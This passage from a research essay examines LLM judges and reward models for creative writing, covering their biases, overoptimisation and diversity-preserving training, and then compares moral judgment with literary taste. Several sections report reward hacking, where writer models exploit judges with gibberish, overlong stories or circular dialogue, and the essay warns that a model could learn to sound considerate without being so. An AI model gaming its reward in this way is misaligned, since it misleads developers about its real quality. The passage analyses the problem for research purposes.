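Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that such text can short-circuit a model's judgment but doubted that people are very different. He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares ten winning entries from a flash fiction competition with ten stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from recognised GPT-4o's as kitschy, even when they preferred them.

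People fall for cheap effects too, but these readers could enjoy a story and still see that it was kitsch. Heilig's models gave high marks to nonsense when he asked specifically about literary quality. The practical risk is also different, because a developer can use one model, with its blind spot, to judge millions of texts that nobody reads. Shevlin similarly calls AI work with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

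### Whether the judge's taste follows the writer's

Heilig warns that models could pass on tastes like this as developers use them to judge other models' work. Predictable writing might spread the same way. If the training that makes a model's writing predictable also taught it to reward predictable writing, each new model trained against such a judge would write more predictably than the last.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. Each of seven checkpoints wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. The study then used the other family's base model to measure how surprising each story was, as the average negative log-probability per token. Post-training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less. Almost all of this drop came at the imitation stage.

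Every checkpoint also served as a judge of 200 pairs of stories by the other family. It saw each pair in both orders and chose between the letters A and B. The study then fitted

P(chooses x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories. As a separate check of basic competence, each judge compared stories with copies whose words were in random order.

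| Judge | b, asked which is "better" | Chose intact story as "better" | Chose intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 imitation | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 preference training | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr imitation | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr preference training | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

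The judges' preference for predictable stories hardly changed. For a typical pair, OLMo-2's preference for the more predictable story grew from 2.3 percentage points to 2.8, while Zephyr's estimates moved the other way. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a larger shift towards predictable writing, of up to about 3 points on a typical pair and 5 on the pairs that differed most.

The study gives good evidence against a large shift, at least in these two families, but weak evidence about the shift's direction, which is given by the sign of b. Each pair compared stories from two stages of training, and the later story was usually more predictable, so a judge might have been responding to something other than predictability that also changes with training. When the study controlled for the stage, b became positive for some of OLMo-2's trained judges.

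Training did make the models worse at judging creativity. Both base models almost always recognised that a story was more creative than its scrambled copy, but none of the five trained judges reached the 80% needed to pass. Four of them mostly picked whichever text came first. Zephyr's imitation-trained model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. The study suggests that this model took "creative" to mean unusual, whether or not the text made sense. That resembles Heilig's result, although he tested far larger models and asked for ratings of literary quality.

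This fault could easily go unnoticed, because on pairs of real stories the same judges gave varied answers that didn't depend too heavily on the order of the stories. It would become serious if a developer trained a writer to win the comparison "which is more creative?", because the writer would be rewarded for moving towards word salad.

When asked about creativity, the trained judges also favoured longer stories more strongly than their base models did. Swapping the order of the stories changed OLMo-2's verdict by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 15 for its base model. Even when asked which story was better, no judge reliably detected that a story answered the wrong prompt.

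The two researchers then tried to make pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, using Zephyr's final model as the writer. Asking the model for a story it would write less than 10% of the time didn't make the stories less predictable. Sampling more randomly did, but it also produced contradictions, such as a map of a river that "hasn't existed for centuries". Choosing the least predictable of several normally sampled stories also selected some broken ones. When the researchers compared eight pairs without knowing how the stories had been made, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that marks down unpredictable stories by a small model may therefore often be right.

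### The preference for machine prose

Finished models tend to favour AI writing. GPT-4o, for example, preferred AI-written paragraphs to those of famous authors. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found a similar preference for stories by much newer models. They collected 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. People and one open-source model rated the stories out of five on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written each one.

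People rated the AI and human stories about equally on most qualities, with AI stories ahead on authenticity and elaboration. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. Its gap on novelty was 0.70 points, compared with 0.15 for people. On creativity, the gaps were similar, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for people. But the judge gave all 100 AI stories the maximum score of five for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90, so its gap could not have been larger. The judge's ratings also poorly matched people's ratings of the human stories, with rank correlations of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

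General readers can share model judges' preference for AI-written stories. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), model judges rated AI stories 1.85 points above human ones, and general readers rated them 1.19 points above. The models correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written a story 71% of the time, compared with 81% for general readers and 94% for experts.

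Predictability is one possible cause. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that model judges score easily predicted text higher than people do, whoever wrote it, and that this explains the judges' apparent preference for their own writing. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' study also scored stories higher for originality and novelty when it found them easier to predict. But AI stories are usually more predictable, so the judge could have been responding to some other feature of machine prose.

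These findings are consistent with the small shifts in OLMo-2 and Zephyr, because Tutone and Wataoka studied what finished judges prefer, and a judge can have a strong preference that post-training did little to create. OLMo-2's base model, for example, already leaned towards predictable stories. The study of OLMo-2 and Zephyr also used no human stories, so it can't show whether post-training makes a judge favour AI prose over human prose for reasons other than predictability.

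### Which faults need a writer to exploit them

Several of these faults are present in a judge before anyone trains a writer against it. They include the preference for machine prose, sensitivity to order, high ratings for nonsense and the confusion about creativity. Post-training may have caused some of them, but researchers found them all by testing finished judges on fixed sets of texts.

Such a fault affects the writer's training only if the writer can raise its score by changing what it writes. Tutone and colleagues' judge gave every AI story the same score for creativity. Used as a reward, that score would not change an AI writer, because a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. The bias could still do harm in other ways, for example if a developer used the judge to choose between human and AI stories for a training set. A bonus that grew as prose became more machine-like would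 change the writer, and even a small lead in score would have a large effect when the drift penalty is weak.

Optimisation turns a rare error into a habit, as it did with the gibberish, and drives a neglected quality towards its minimum. Before training starts, developers can test the judge on nonsense, scrambled stories and self-praise. These tests take little effort and would have caught the trouble with "more creative". During training, developers also need readers to compare new stories with those from earlier checkpoints, and they need to stop when readers no longer prefer the new ones, even if the score is still climbing.

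## Training methods that have improved the writing

If a writing model picks up its judge's faults, training it with a better judge should improve its writing. Several teams have tested this, and others have changed the training to keep the model's writing more varied. Their results are mostly encouraging, though few are based on the judgments of readers who clearly had no part in the work.

### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

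In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta set out to build a judge that prefers expert prose to a chatbot's. They took well-written computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or introduction, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged the sections and preferred the AI's to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the AI's version scored higher every time.

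Such rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that the section should convey. The models covered everything listed and made each section a summary of the whole paper, while the human authors had left out material that belonged in other sections.

To correct this, the researchers repeated three steps:

1. They collected expert passages and had a model write its own version of each.
2. They had a language model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages scored higher than the model's.
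3. They trained the writing model to score well on the new rubrics, then looked for faults that remained.

Thirteen papers were enough to fit the first rubrics, with eight used for revising them and five for checking the revisions. On those five, the AI's sections initially scored 4.2 points higher than the authors' on a ten-point scale. After five revisions, the authors' sections scored 2.76 points higher. The revised instructions put staying within the section's purpose first and include the heading "Omission Is a Virtue". So people could have written down at least part of what the earlier rubrics missed, but finding it took a search through examples.

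The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, on 2,244 sections, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. The table gives scores from a different judge, GPT-5.6, scaled so that the original authors' writing always scores 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
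| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round of training is a clear case of overoptimisation. Qwen overtook the human authors on the rubrics it trained on, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. The researchers had fitted the second set to expose the trained model's faults, and the other models in the table did well on it, so training had evidently introduced faults that those models didn't have. A second round on both sets repaired the damage. Qwen tied with Claude 5.5 Opus on the third set, which is the fairest test because Qwen never trained on it.

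Human readers made only 38 comparisons. The researchers compared versions of 18 sections from their own papers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained Qwen to the untrained one 16 times. They also preferred it for 19 of 20 story continuations. These results are too lopsided to be chance, but the judges had designed the method and knew what it rewarded. They compared the trained model only with its untrained version, and nobody asked readers whether the published sections were better than the AI's, as the method assumes. Meta's Jason Weston nevertheless announced that "we've solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026).

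Some evidence suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a human wrote the text. The best-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6's writing by 1.39 points, and the worst-written by only 0.37. However, a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, seems to have supplied those quality ratings, as it did when the researchers chose the 13 papers.

Writing a good section is also much easier than writing a good book. Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, which draws on several years of using models as writing assistants, reports that they have improved only a little and are still poor at organising well-established science.

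### What the story rubrics missed

For fiction, Li and colleagues used public-domain novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners to fit and test the rubrics. The model read about 2,500 words of a novel and had to write the next 300 in the same voice. One round of training raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The novelists' own continuations got 10, and the best commercial model, Claude 5 Opus, got 6.8. Before training, Qwen often ignored the author's style and relied on similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

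The researchers also counted features of the prose that a program can measure. In another experiment, they multiplied the rubric score by a second score for how closely these counts matched the novelist's.

| Feature | Novelists | Before training | Rubrics only | Rubrics and counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
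| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubrics alone doubled the length of the model's sentences, well past the novelists' average. The model seems to have learned that admired old novels have longer sentences and more semicolons than chatbot prose, and overdone both. The rubric judge gave the same score to the model with 27-word sentences and the one with 20-word sentences, so it couldn't have corrected this. The long sentences may also have helped the researchers recognise the trained model in their blind comparison.

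Neither the rubrics nor the counts measure variety across stories. Continuing a particular novel limits how often a model can reuse its usual characters, so a better test would be to ask the trained model for a hundred stories from scratch.

The method did much less for Wikipedia articles, where Qwen's score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen or the judge used to train it was too weak. The task may also have required knowledge that rubrics can't teach, since the model received only an article's title and a section heading and had to supply the facts from memory.

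Another way to correct a judge is to add penalties as the writing model learns to exploit it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that did this while training a model on creative writing. It had added a penalty for dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles by step 10, one for garbled fragments by step 15, and one for stories of well over 2,000 words by step 25. A later penalty targets stories of over 2,500 words with repeated epilogues, which suggests that the first length penalty hadn't been enough.

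### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity*, a paper from Alibaba, also attributed the problem to the judge, but trained its own on choices between stories. Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. They gave no reasons, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses that agreed with the screenwriter regardless of which story came first, and trained a generative reward model to imitate them. They then improved the model's verdicts with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several language models had agreed.

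On 500 test pairs labelled by screenwriters, the largest version agreed with them 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scalar reward model of the same size agreed 54.1% of the time. Another scalar model reached 78% on Reddit's votes, so this one's low score may be due more to how it was trained than to any general weakness of scalar models.

The writing model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. It first learned to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several continuations for each prompt, and the judge compared them with one of the continuations picked at random. Those that beat it received a reward of +1, and the others received −1. Human annotators then compared the finished model's stories with those of other models on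 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model after imitation only | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary training against the scalar model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of what each stage contributed. Leaving out ties, the finished model beat its imitation-only version at odds of 4.1 to 1 and Gemini at 2.3 to 1. If the results follow the Bradley-Terry formula, Gemini would beat the imitation-only version at odds of

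4.1 / 2.3 ≈ 1.8

or 64% of the time. Imitating novels had therefore probably left the model behind Gemini, and the trained judge took it past. By the same reasoning, ordinary training against the scalar model would beat imitation alone only about 56% of the time. A judge that is barely better than guessing apparently teaches a writer very little, while one that is right about two times in three can teach it a good deal.

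A more direct test supports this. The researchers repeated their full training procedure with the scalar model as the judge, and annotators preferred the version trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time.

This is better evidence than Meta's 38 comparisons because it covers many more prompts and includes a strong rival model. The paper's account of the comparison omits whether any of the annotators had also labelled training data, so it is unclear how independent they were. They also judged stories singly, and a model could win every such comparison while writing much the same story each time.

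Readers can miss this kind of repetition at first. thezvi's *AI #176 Part 1* reports that one user was impressed by the first story he got from Anthropic's Claude Fable, then noticed that the model kept writing similar ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted there, saw a big improvement over earlier models but still found giant mistakes in its plots. Both reactions were informal and did not come from blind tests.

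### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

Another method starts from the idea that post-training should change how a model writes without changing what it chooses to write about. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, split the probability of a story into two parts:

P(story | prompt) = sum over plans of P(plan | prompt) × P(story | prompt, plan)

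A plan here is a short list of tags, such as a topic, a location and the names of characters. A base model has learned a wide range of plans from books and web pages. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces that range with the much narrower range found in its example answers, although developers usually want only to improve the prose.

Springer and colleagues added tags to the text during pretraining, so that the model learned to write a plan before each passage. They tagged the fine-tuning examples too, but didn't train the model to predict those tags. The finished model writes a plan as it learned to in pretraining, then writes the story as it learned to in fine-tuning, and the reader sees only the story.

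They tested this by asking for stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled eight features of each story, including its genre, location and main character. They then computed the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the stories differ more.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With plans | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
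| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The headline result of 85% is the best of the three, but even 56% is a large effect. Almost all of the effect disappeared when the largest model wrote stories without first writing a plan. Adding tags only during fine-tuning didn't work well either, so developers can't easily apply the method to a model that has finished pretraining.

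This also helps explain why more fine-tuning sometimes narrows a model and sometimes doesn't. In a separate experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Ordinary fine-tuning made the output about as narrow as the data. More examples from a narrow collection therefore train the model to match that narrowness more closely, whereas more answers from a varied group of people can widen its range, as Skobelev and colleagues found with surveys.

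A language model judged the quality of these stories, with no human readers. By its scores, the planned stories were much more varied than ordinary ones of similar quality. The published samples are still weak, as expected from such small models. One includes the line "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another".

The experiment also stopped after fine-tuning. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports that the variety of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's outputs fell again during preference training and once more during reinforcement learning. Those later stages could also make the plans less varied by rewarding the model for choosing the ones that score best, unless developers protect that variety there.

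### Rewarding good stories that are also rare

Developers can also put variety into the reward itself. The method called DARLING, as *Creative Priming* (2026) describes it, has the model write G answers to a prompt, and a classifier sorts them into groups that say essentially the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by

D = (G − size of the answer's group) / (G − 1)

Suppose a model writes seven stories about a lighthouse, each with a quality of 8, and one about a bakery, with a quality of 6. Each lighthouse story has D = 1/7 and gets a reward of 8 × 1/7 ≈ 1.1. The bakery story has D = 1 and gets a reward of 6, so training shifts the model towards bakery stories.

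The shift stops when both kinds earn the same on average. If a share p of the stories are about lighthouses, the average D for a lighthouse story is 1 − p, and for a bakery story it is p. Setting the two rewards equal gives

8 × (1 − p) = 6 × p, so p = 8/14 ≈ 57%

With the variety term, the model still writes both kinds of story, but more of the better kind. Without that term or a drift penalty, it would end up writing only lighthouse stories.

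The method can also preserve some bad writing. At that balance each story earns about 3.4 on average, so a third kind of story would survive if its quality were above 3.4, which is less than half the quality of the best. The problem is worse with raw scores from a reward model, which have no natural zero. Adding ten to all of them makes quality differences matter less after the multiplication by D, so in the example a third kind of story could survive with an original score below zero. One version in *Creative Priming* avoids this by first converting the score to a number between 0 and 1, centred on a chosen standard of quality.

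This reward also doesn't stop a model from returning to the same subject across prompts. If one story in every group of eight is about a lighthouse, that story counts as rare every time.

In at least one study of this kind of training, people rated both quality and variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares three methods on 30 prompts, with five stories per method for each prompt. Three people rated every set of five stories from 1 to 5.

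| Method | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| DivLM (the paper's own) | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |

DivLM's stories were much more varied than DQO's and just as good, so variety can be increased without lowering quality. DDPO did better on the automatic measure of variety than in people's judgments of it, perhaps because readers don't give much credit for differences between bad stories. A developer who relied on the automatic measure could therefore mistake incoherent stories for varied ones.

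Other methods have only been evaluated automatically. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) adds creativity tags to fine-tuning examples and reports more variety at roughly the same quality, which it measures partly with WQRM. *RISE-RL* (2026) encourages exploration during training on rubrics, and uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge quality and a DeepSeek model to judge variety. Human readers still need to confirm both results, given how model judges treat fiction. If a model is already trained, asking it for several stories with their probabilities, as in *Verbalized Sampling*, is much easier than retraining it.

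### Good examples and choices between drafts

Li and colleagues argue that reward models trained on rankings by non-experts can't recognise expert quality. AI companies address this by hiring better raters. Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* reports that Surge, which supplies training data to leading labs, has poets and other published writers rate and comment on pairs of AI texts. Another supplier, Contra, says top professionals can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for such work. Surge's Nick Heiner acknowledges that the result also depends on the taste of whoever selects the experts and writes their instructions.

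Better raters can still only choose among the drafts they are shown. If a model's stories all deserve between 3 and 5 out of 10, a poet can label thousands of pairs without ever seeing an 8. The labels show which differences between weak stories are improvements, but not how far each improvement should go. If the better drafts happened to have longer sentences, the reward model may favor ever longer ones. A passage by a good novelist shows how long the sentences should be, which is why comparing Qwen's prose with the novelists' own helped.

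The problem is more serious when the model is also the judge. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (dbreunig, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot first trained its Kimi K2 model on preference data, then had it score pairs of its own answers against rubrics. One criterion favoured brief answers without unnecessary detail, which suits an email better than a novel. *UniCreative* likewise rewards drafts by comparing them with one another, without reference text.

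Training on choices between drafts can make a model write better than the experts it imitates. Once it writes as well as they do, it can't improve by imitating their texts, but a reader can still pick the better of two drafts. The Alibaba model seems to have overtaken Gemini this way, although Gemini wrote the analyses that first trained its judge. WQRM's success at picking the best of 20 edits depended on some of those edits being good.

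It therefore makes sense to train first on good examples and then, once most of the drafts are worth choosing between, on expert readers' choices. The models fine-tuned on single authors' books are good candidates, since MFA-trained readers already liked the passages these models wrote. In a fair test, those readers would choose between new drafts during training. Other readers would then judge several stories from each finished model together, so that they could notice repeated plots as well as better prose.

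## Where ethics resembles taste and where it differs

The argument that reward models will fail with ethics because they fail with literary taste has four premises:

1. No set of written rules captures good moral judgment or good taste, so a model has to learn both largely from examples.
2. Neither has an answer key, so the examples are only as good as the people who label them, and those people disagree.
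3. These two features caused reward models' failures with fiction.
4. The moral judgments that people will want from AI systems are as fine as the literary judgments that reward models get wrong.

The first premise is probably true, but it predicts less than it seems to. The other three hold for only some moral questions.

### Whether rules run out

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) studied words such as "graceful" and "delicate", which take some sensitivity to apply. A vase is delicate because of features anyone can see, such as pale colours and gentle curves. But no list of such features guarantees delicacy, because a vase with all of them may be insipid. The same pale colour can make one painting delicate and spoil another. Sibley contrasts these words with "intelligent". Being good at chess doesn't establish that someone is intelligent, but enough abilities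 of that kind do.

Sibley also imagines a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from careful observation. He often says the right thing, but he is guessing, and a slight change in the object could ruin his calculations. This fairly describes a reward model that does well on a benchmark by detecting chatbot prose.

However, Sibley's argument is about what we are entitled to conclude from a description. He accepts that grace depends on visible features, so a pattern may connect them even if nobody can state it. A reward model has every word of a story as input, and a good enough guesser with that much information might nearly always be right. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that the gap between evaluative words and plain descriptions has general causes that aren't specific to evaluation. No list of measurements picks out all chairs either, yet models recognise chairs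 in photographs very well. The lack of a rule is therefore a reason to learn from examples, and we shouldn't expect that learning to fail because of it.

Sibley didn't extend his claim to ethics. He even lists "courageous" with "intelligent" as a word we justify by pointing to what someone regularly does. The case for extending the claim comes from John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). A kind person notices other people's feelings, but must also notice when somebody's rights matter more, so real kindness requires a sense of fairness and eventually every other virtue. McDowell argues that however carefully someone wrote this down as rules, they would find cases where applying the rules mechanically struck them as wrong.

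McDowell argues that moral judgment can be consistent even when no rule fixes what counts as treating a new case in the same way. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man told to keep adding 2 gets to 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing what he did before. Nothing the man had written earlier ruled this out. Even arithmetic therefore relies on people sharing a sense of what is similar to what, and relying on that sense openly does not make moral judgment less rational.

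McDowell argues that pupils who are taught what to do in a few cases, with some explanation, can handle new ones because they share human nature and a way of life with their teachers, not because they have guessed a hidden formula. This raises a concern about teaching values to a reward model by example, because the model has no human upbringing and might extend its labelled cases in ways people would find plainly wrong. It does start from a language model trained on a large amount of human writing, which may supply much of the shared sense of which cases are alike, but only tests on unfamiliar cases can show how much.

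A defender of rules can object that when a rule and a moral reaction conflict, the reaction, not the rule, may be wrong. McDowell's argument depends on at least some of these reactions being right. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle how many exceptions a good moral code would need.

*Moral particularism* goes further than McDowell's view. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, holds that a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that an act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against an intrusive law. New facts can also reverse a judgment more than once. In an example from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when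 we learn that it led to many more deaths. A model that reads the whole case could learn such reversals, but a rubric that gives each feature a fixed number of points can't represent them.

Opponents of particularism reply that the reversals may themselves follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out one of their arguments, which is that wise people judge new cases reliably and could do so only if a limited number of considerations matter and a limited number of conditions strengthen, cancel or reverse them. Some particularists answer that wise people may fail in utterly novel circumstances. If the opponents are right, a model could learn the pattern from enough examples, even if nobody can write it down. But if these particularists are right, both models and the people who would have to correct them will fail in novel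 cases.

### Who counts as a good judge

Without an answer key, a developer has to decide whose labels to trust. The philosopher David Hume proposed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that the standard in art is the joint verdict of good critics. For Hume, a good critic has sound sense, perceives fine detail, is practised at judging art, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice.

Hume explains fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one complains of a hint of leather and the other of a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Some people evidently perceive what others miss, and here the key was independent proof. Hume thinks accepted principles can provide such proof in literature. We show a bad critic that he responds to some quality where it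 is obvious, then show that the same quality is present, more faintly, in the work he misjudged.

Astral Codex Ten's *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste* doubts that sophisticated taste tracks anything like an objective standard. Sophisticated people admired Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and would have laughed at anyone who built it in 1950. They also disagree fiercely with one another, and politics has decided some of their disputes. The essay compares them to priests who know an elaborate set of arbitrary purity rules and are sincerely disgusted when someone breaks one.

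Hume would reply that fashions pass, while Homer has pleased readers for two thousand years. This is a reasonable answer for Homer, but a developer who needs labels this month can't wait to see which works last. The objection also applies to ethics, since people brought up under the same moral code can agree for the same reason as the priests.

Hume's qualifications for a critic, including practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice, also seem useful for judging a moral question such as a quarrel between friends. But it is harder to say who has them in ethics than in taste. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the obvious candidates, professional philosophers, alongside two comparison groups. They varied the order of hypothetical cases, including some about different ways of causing harm. The order affected all the groups' judgments by similar amounts,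 and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In their second study (2015), the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or among people told to pause and consider other ways of describing the case.

Some of this may come from a wish to be consistent, since someone who has just condemned one killing may feel bound to condemn a similar one. Even so, a label that depends on which case came first is a poor guide to the second case. These findings count against simply hiring philosophers to label moral dilemmas, as developers hire trained writers to label fiction, but they leave open the possibility that some people judge better than others. Philosophers train mainly in argument, and McDowell's wise person need not be articulate. Experienced nurses or mediators might do better on the kinds of case they know, but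 someone would have to test that, which would again require a standard.

### Whether people treat moral disagreement like a difference in taste

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked 50 Princeton undergraduates about 26 statements. These concerned facts, social conventions, ethics (such as that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad) and taste (such as that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement, and whether it was true, false or an opinion. The researchers then told them that somebody disagreed with them about five statements on which they had strong views, and asked whether the other person was mistaken or whether both might be right.

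A belief counted as fully objective if the student called it true or false and said that someone who disagreed was surely mistaken. It counted as least objective if the student called it an opinion and thought nobody had to be mistaken. By this measure, the students treated ethical statements as much more objective than taste and almost as objective as scientific fact. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) found the same ordering, although younger people rated ethical statements as less objective than older people did.

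Responses varied a lot around these averages. According to *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a later review, almost 30% of the responses to the question about disagreement in Goodwin and Darley's study treated ethics as subjective, as did almost half of the responses to the question about truth. Most people treated the statement about robbery as objective but many other moral statements as opinions. *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, which used a different survey design, found that most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues.

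*Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) makes a narrower claim that fits much of this evidence. When two people disagree about whether a harmful act is wrong, and the act seems unjust, most people think only the one who condemns it is right. An earlier team found that people become more willing to call both sides right when the two come from radically different cultures or species, but Sousa and colleagues dispute that team's methods.

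People seem to accept disagreement about beauty more readily than disagreement about ethics, although Kant thought that someone who calls a thing beautiful is asking everyone to agree. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova et al., 2019) surveyed more than 2,000 people in 19 countries about aesthetic disagreements. The answers varied by country, but most people did not treat their own aesthetic judgments as valid for everyone.

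This evidence suggests how people will react to a model trained on pooled choices. A reader whose favourite kind of story is outvoted may not mind, but someone who believes that the majority approves of an injustice won't accept the majority's verdict as a reasonable compromise. The evidence doesn't settle whether moral truths exist. It doesn't measure agreement either, since two people can each be certain that the other is wrong about abortion.

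### What ethics has that taste lacks

Ethics has widely shared prohibitions, though lists of them can exaggerate the agreement. Hume points out that writers everywhere praise justice and condemn cruelty partly because the words already contain praise and blame. Homer and the French author Fénelon both admired prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses lies constantly, while Fénelon's hero risks his life to avoid a lie. A model would similarly learn little about what to do from an instruction to "be kind". Agreement is better evidence of shared values when the act is described neutrally. Nearly everyone confidently condemns poisoning a stranger to inherit money, which is not true of any literary fault.

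People also have to give reasons for moral judgments and apply those reasons consistently. Hume's reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without explaining why, but someone who condemns a stranger's lie and excuses the same lie by a friend has to point to a relevant difference. Developers can therefore test a model without knowing the correct verdict on a case, by swapping the names or nationalities in it and checking whether the model's verdict changes. The test works only where people agree that the change is irrelevant, since particularists are right that a small detail can sometimes reverse a moral judgment. Fiction allows fewer such tests, because changing a character's name can make a story better or worse.

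Third, moral choices affect people who can object. A tenant can't opt out of an unfair eviction the way a reader can stop reading a story they dislike. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On that view, one person's serious complaint can outweigh the mild preferences of many. A reward model that pools choices doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person, so pooling is a worse fit for ethics than for fiction.

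Finally, breaking an artistic rule can improve a work. Hume resisted this idea, arguing that the Italian poet Ariosto pleased readers through his other strengths, despite his incoherent plots. But he conceded that if the supposed faults really do please, they aren't faults and critics should change the rule. Pleasure can't excuse a moral fault, since a fraud is still wrong if it delights everyone but the victim. Moral codes do change, and people who break them sometimes turn out to be right, but they have to justify themselves to others by argument. An unusual moral verdict from a model therefore calls for more scrutiny than an unusual sentence, which may improve a story.

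### Which failures would carry over

According to the third premise, reward models fail on fiction because fiction lacks rules and the models rely on disputed labels. This is true of some failures. Low agreement limits how well any model can predict one person's choice, and pooling people's labels misrepresents groups that want different things. Both problems should appear wherever people disagree about ethics.

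Overoptimisation can happen whenever the score is imperfect, even in a subject with right answers. The risk is therefore greater than the argument from taste implies, because clear moral rules wouldn't remove it. For example, a model trained to sound considerate to a judge could learn to score highly without being considerate.

In ethics, a loss of variety would do harm mainly on questions where reasonable people differ, such as how much to sacrifice for an ageing parent. If millions of people got the same advice on such a question, one defensible view could crowd out the others. But everyone may want a model to give the same answer each time it is asked the same question about theft, whereas a hundred stories about lighthouses are a failure even if each is good.

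### Avoiding wrongs and choosing the best

The fourth premise conflates two tasks. To avoid clear wrongs, a system needs a threshold that separates unacceptable acts from the rest, while choosing the best of several acceptable acts requires a fine ranking.

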